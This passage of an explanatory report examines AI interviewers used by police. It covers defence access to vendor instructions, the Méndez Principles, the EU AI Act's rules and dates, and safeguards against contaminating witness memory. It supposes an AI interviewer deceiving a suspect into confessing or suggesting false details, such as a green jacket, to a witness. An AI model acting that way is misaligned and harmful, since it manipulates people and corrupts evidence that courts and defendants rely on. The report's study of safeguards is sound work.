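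For the rest, a judge can let the defence's lawyers and experts see the material while forbidding them to share it. American courts have disagreed about this in cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In People v. Superior Court (Chubbs) (2015), a California appeals court let the vendor keep its source code secret. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order. The defence needs less from the vendor of an AI interviewer. It has to read the instructions and run the same version of the model, but it seldom needs the model's internal code. A police force should secure the right to both kinds of access in its contract, and a court should be reluctant to admit disputed details if the vendor still refuses.

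### The Méndez Principles

The main international standard for investigative interviews is the Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering (2021), known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture who led the work on them. Under the six principles, interviewing should be based on science, law and ethics. It should be a complete process for obtaining reliable information with legal safeguards. Interviewers should identify and meet the needs of vulnerable people, and should have specific training. Institutions should be transparent and accountable, and states should adopt national measures to implement the principles.

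The principles are not binding, and their drafters had human interviewers in mind, but a judge can still use them to ask whether anyone checked the witness for vulnerability before the interview began, whether the system sought an account or a confession, and who was responsible for the system and could stop it. The training requirement is the hardest to apply to software. Its nearest equivalent is probably the validation testing already described, together with training for the staff who write the brief.

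### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU AI Act is binding, but it regulates AI systems, not which evidence a criminal court can hear. Some of its rules already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk uses, including employment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027.

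| Subject | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Emotion inference | Bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure | People must be able to know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
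| Recruitment | High-risk duties for systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates | 2 December 2027 |
| Law enforcement | High-risk duties for lie detectors and for systems that assess the reliability of evidence, among others | 2 December 2027 |

The ban on manipulation could cover an interviewer that deceives a suspect into confessing. It fits an altered memory less well, because the ban concerns decisions that people would not otherwise have made. A witness who sincerely reports a bottle because their memory was altered may not have made any such decision.

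The ban on emotion inference does not cover police interviews. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it covers recruitment but applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It would probably not apply to an employer's system that guessed an applicant's mood from typed answers.

The disclosure rule exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, but not those that the public uses to report crimes. A witness who reports the pub fight to a chatbot is therefore entitled to know that it is an AI.

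The duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, documenting how the system works and providing for human oversight, all of which would help a court. But an interviewer that police use only to ask questions and record answers, without scoring anyone's credibility, may not count as high-risk, even though it could contaminate every account it takes. The Act also does not apply to police in Britain, although a British company selling an interviewer in the EU would have to comply.

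### Preventing, detecting and repairing contamination

Each safeguard does a different job, and a force that has only one kind will be exposed to the problems it cannot address.

| Safeguard | Prevents contamination | Detects it | Repairs the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the case file | Yes, for details in the file | No | No |
| Neutral replies | Yes, for confirmation and correction | No | No |
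| Clearing the system between witnesses | Yes, for details from earlier interviews | No | No |
| Free account before any questions | Partly | Yes, as a baseline | Gives the court something to use |
| Complete recording | No | Yes | No |
| Tracing each detail | No | Yes | Shows which details can still be used |
| Independent evidence | No | Sometimes | Can replace the doubtful detail |
| Telling the witness about the error | No | No | Sometimes, in part |
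| Excluding the detail at trial | No | No | Protects the verdict but not the memory |

Recording is essential, but it does not correct the witness's memory. She may still remember a green jacket even after the court has seen exactly how it got into her account.

Her memory is hard to restore because there is no untouched copy, and the jacket may feel more like something she saw each time she pictures it. She may also have forgotten that the system mentioned it first. If an officer now tells her there was no green jacket, he is making another suggestion, and he may be wrong.

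A judge quoted in Michaels overstated the problem by calling a tainted memory "irredeemable". In 2021 the psychologist Aileen Oeberst and colleagues led people to form false childhood memories through repeated interviews. When the researchers then explained that such memories can come from other people's stories or from repeated questioning, many participants gave them up. Rejecting the memories was enough in that study because the events had never happened. The witness to the pub fight, however, did see a man wearing something. Even if she accepts that the green jacket came from the interviewer, she may not be able to recall what he actually wore, and the police will then need another source.
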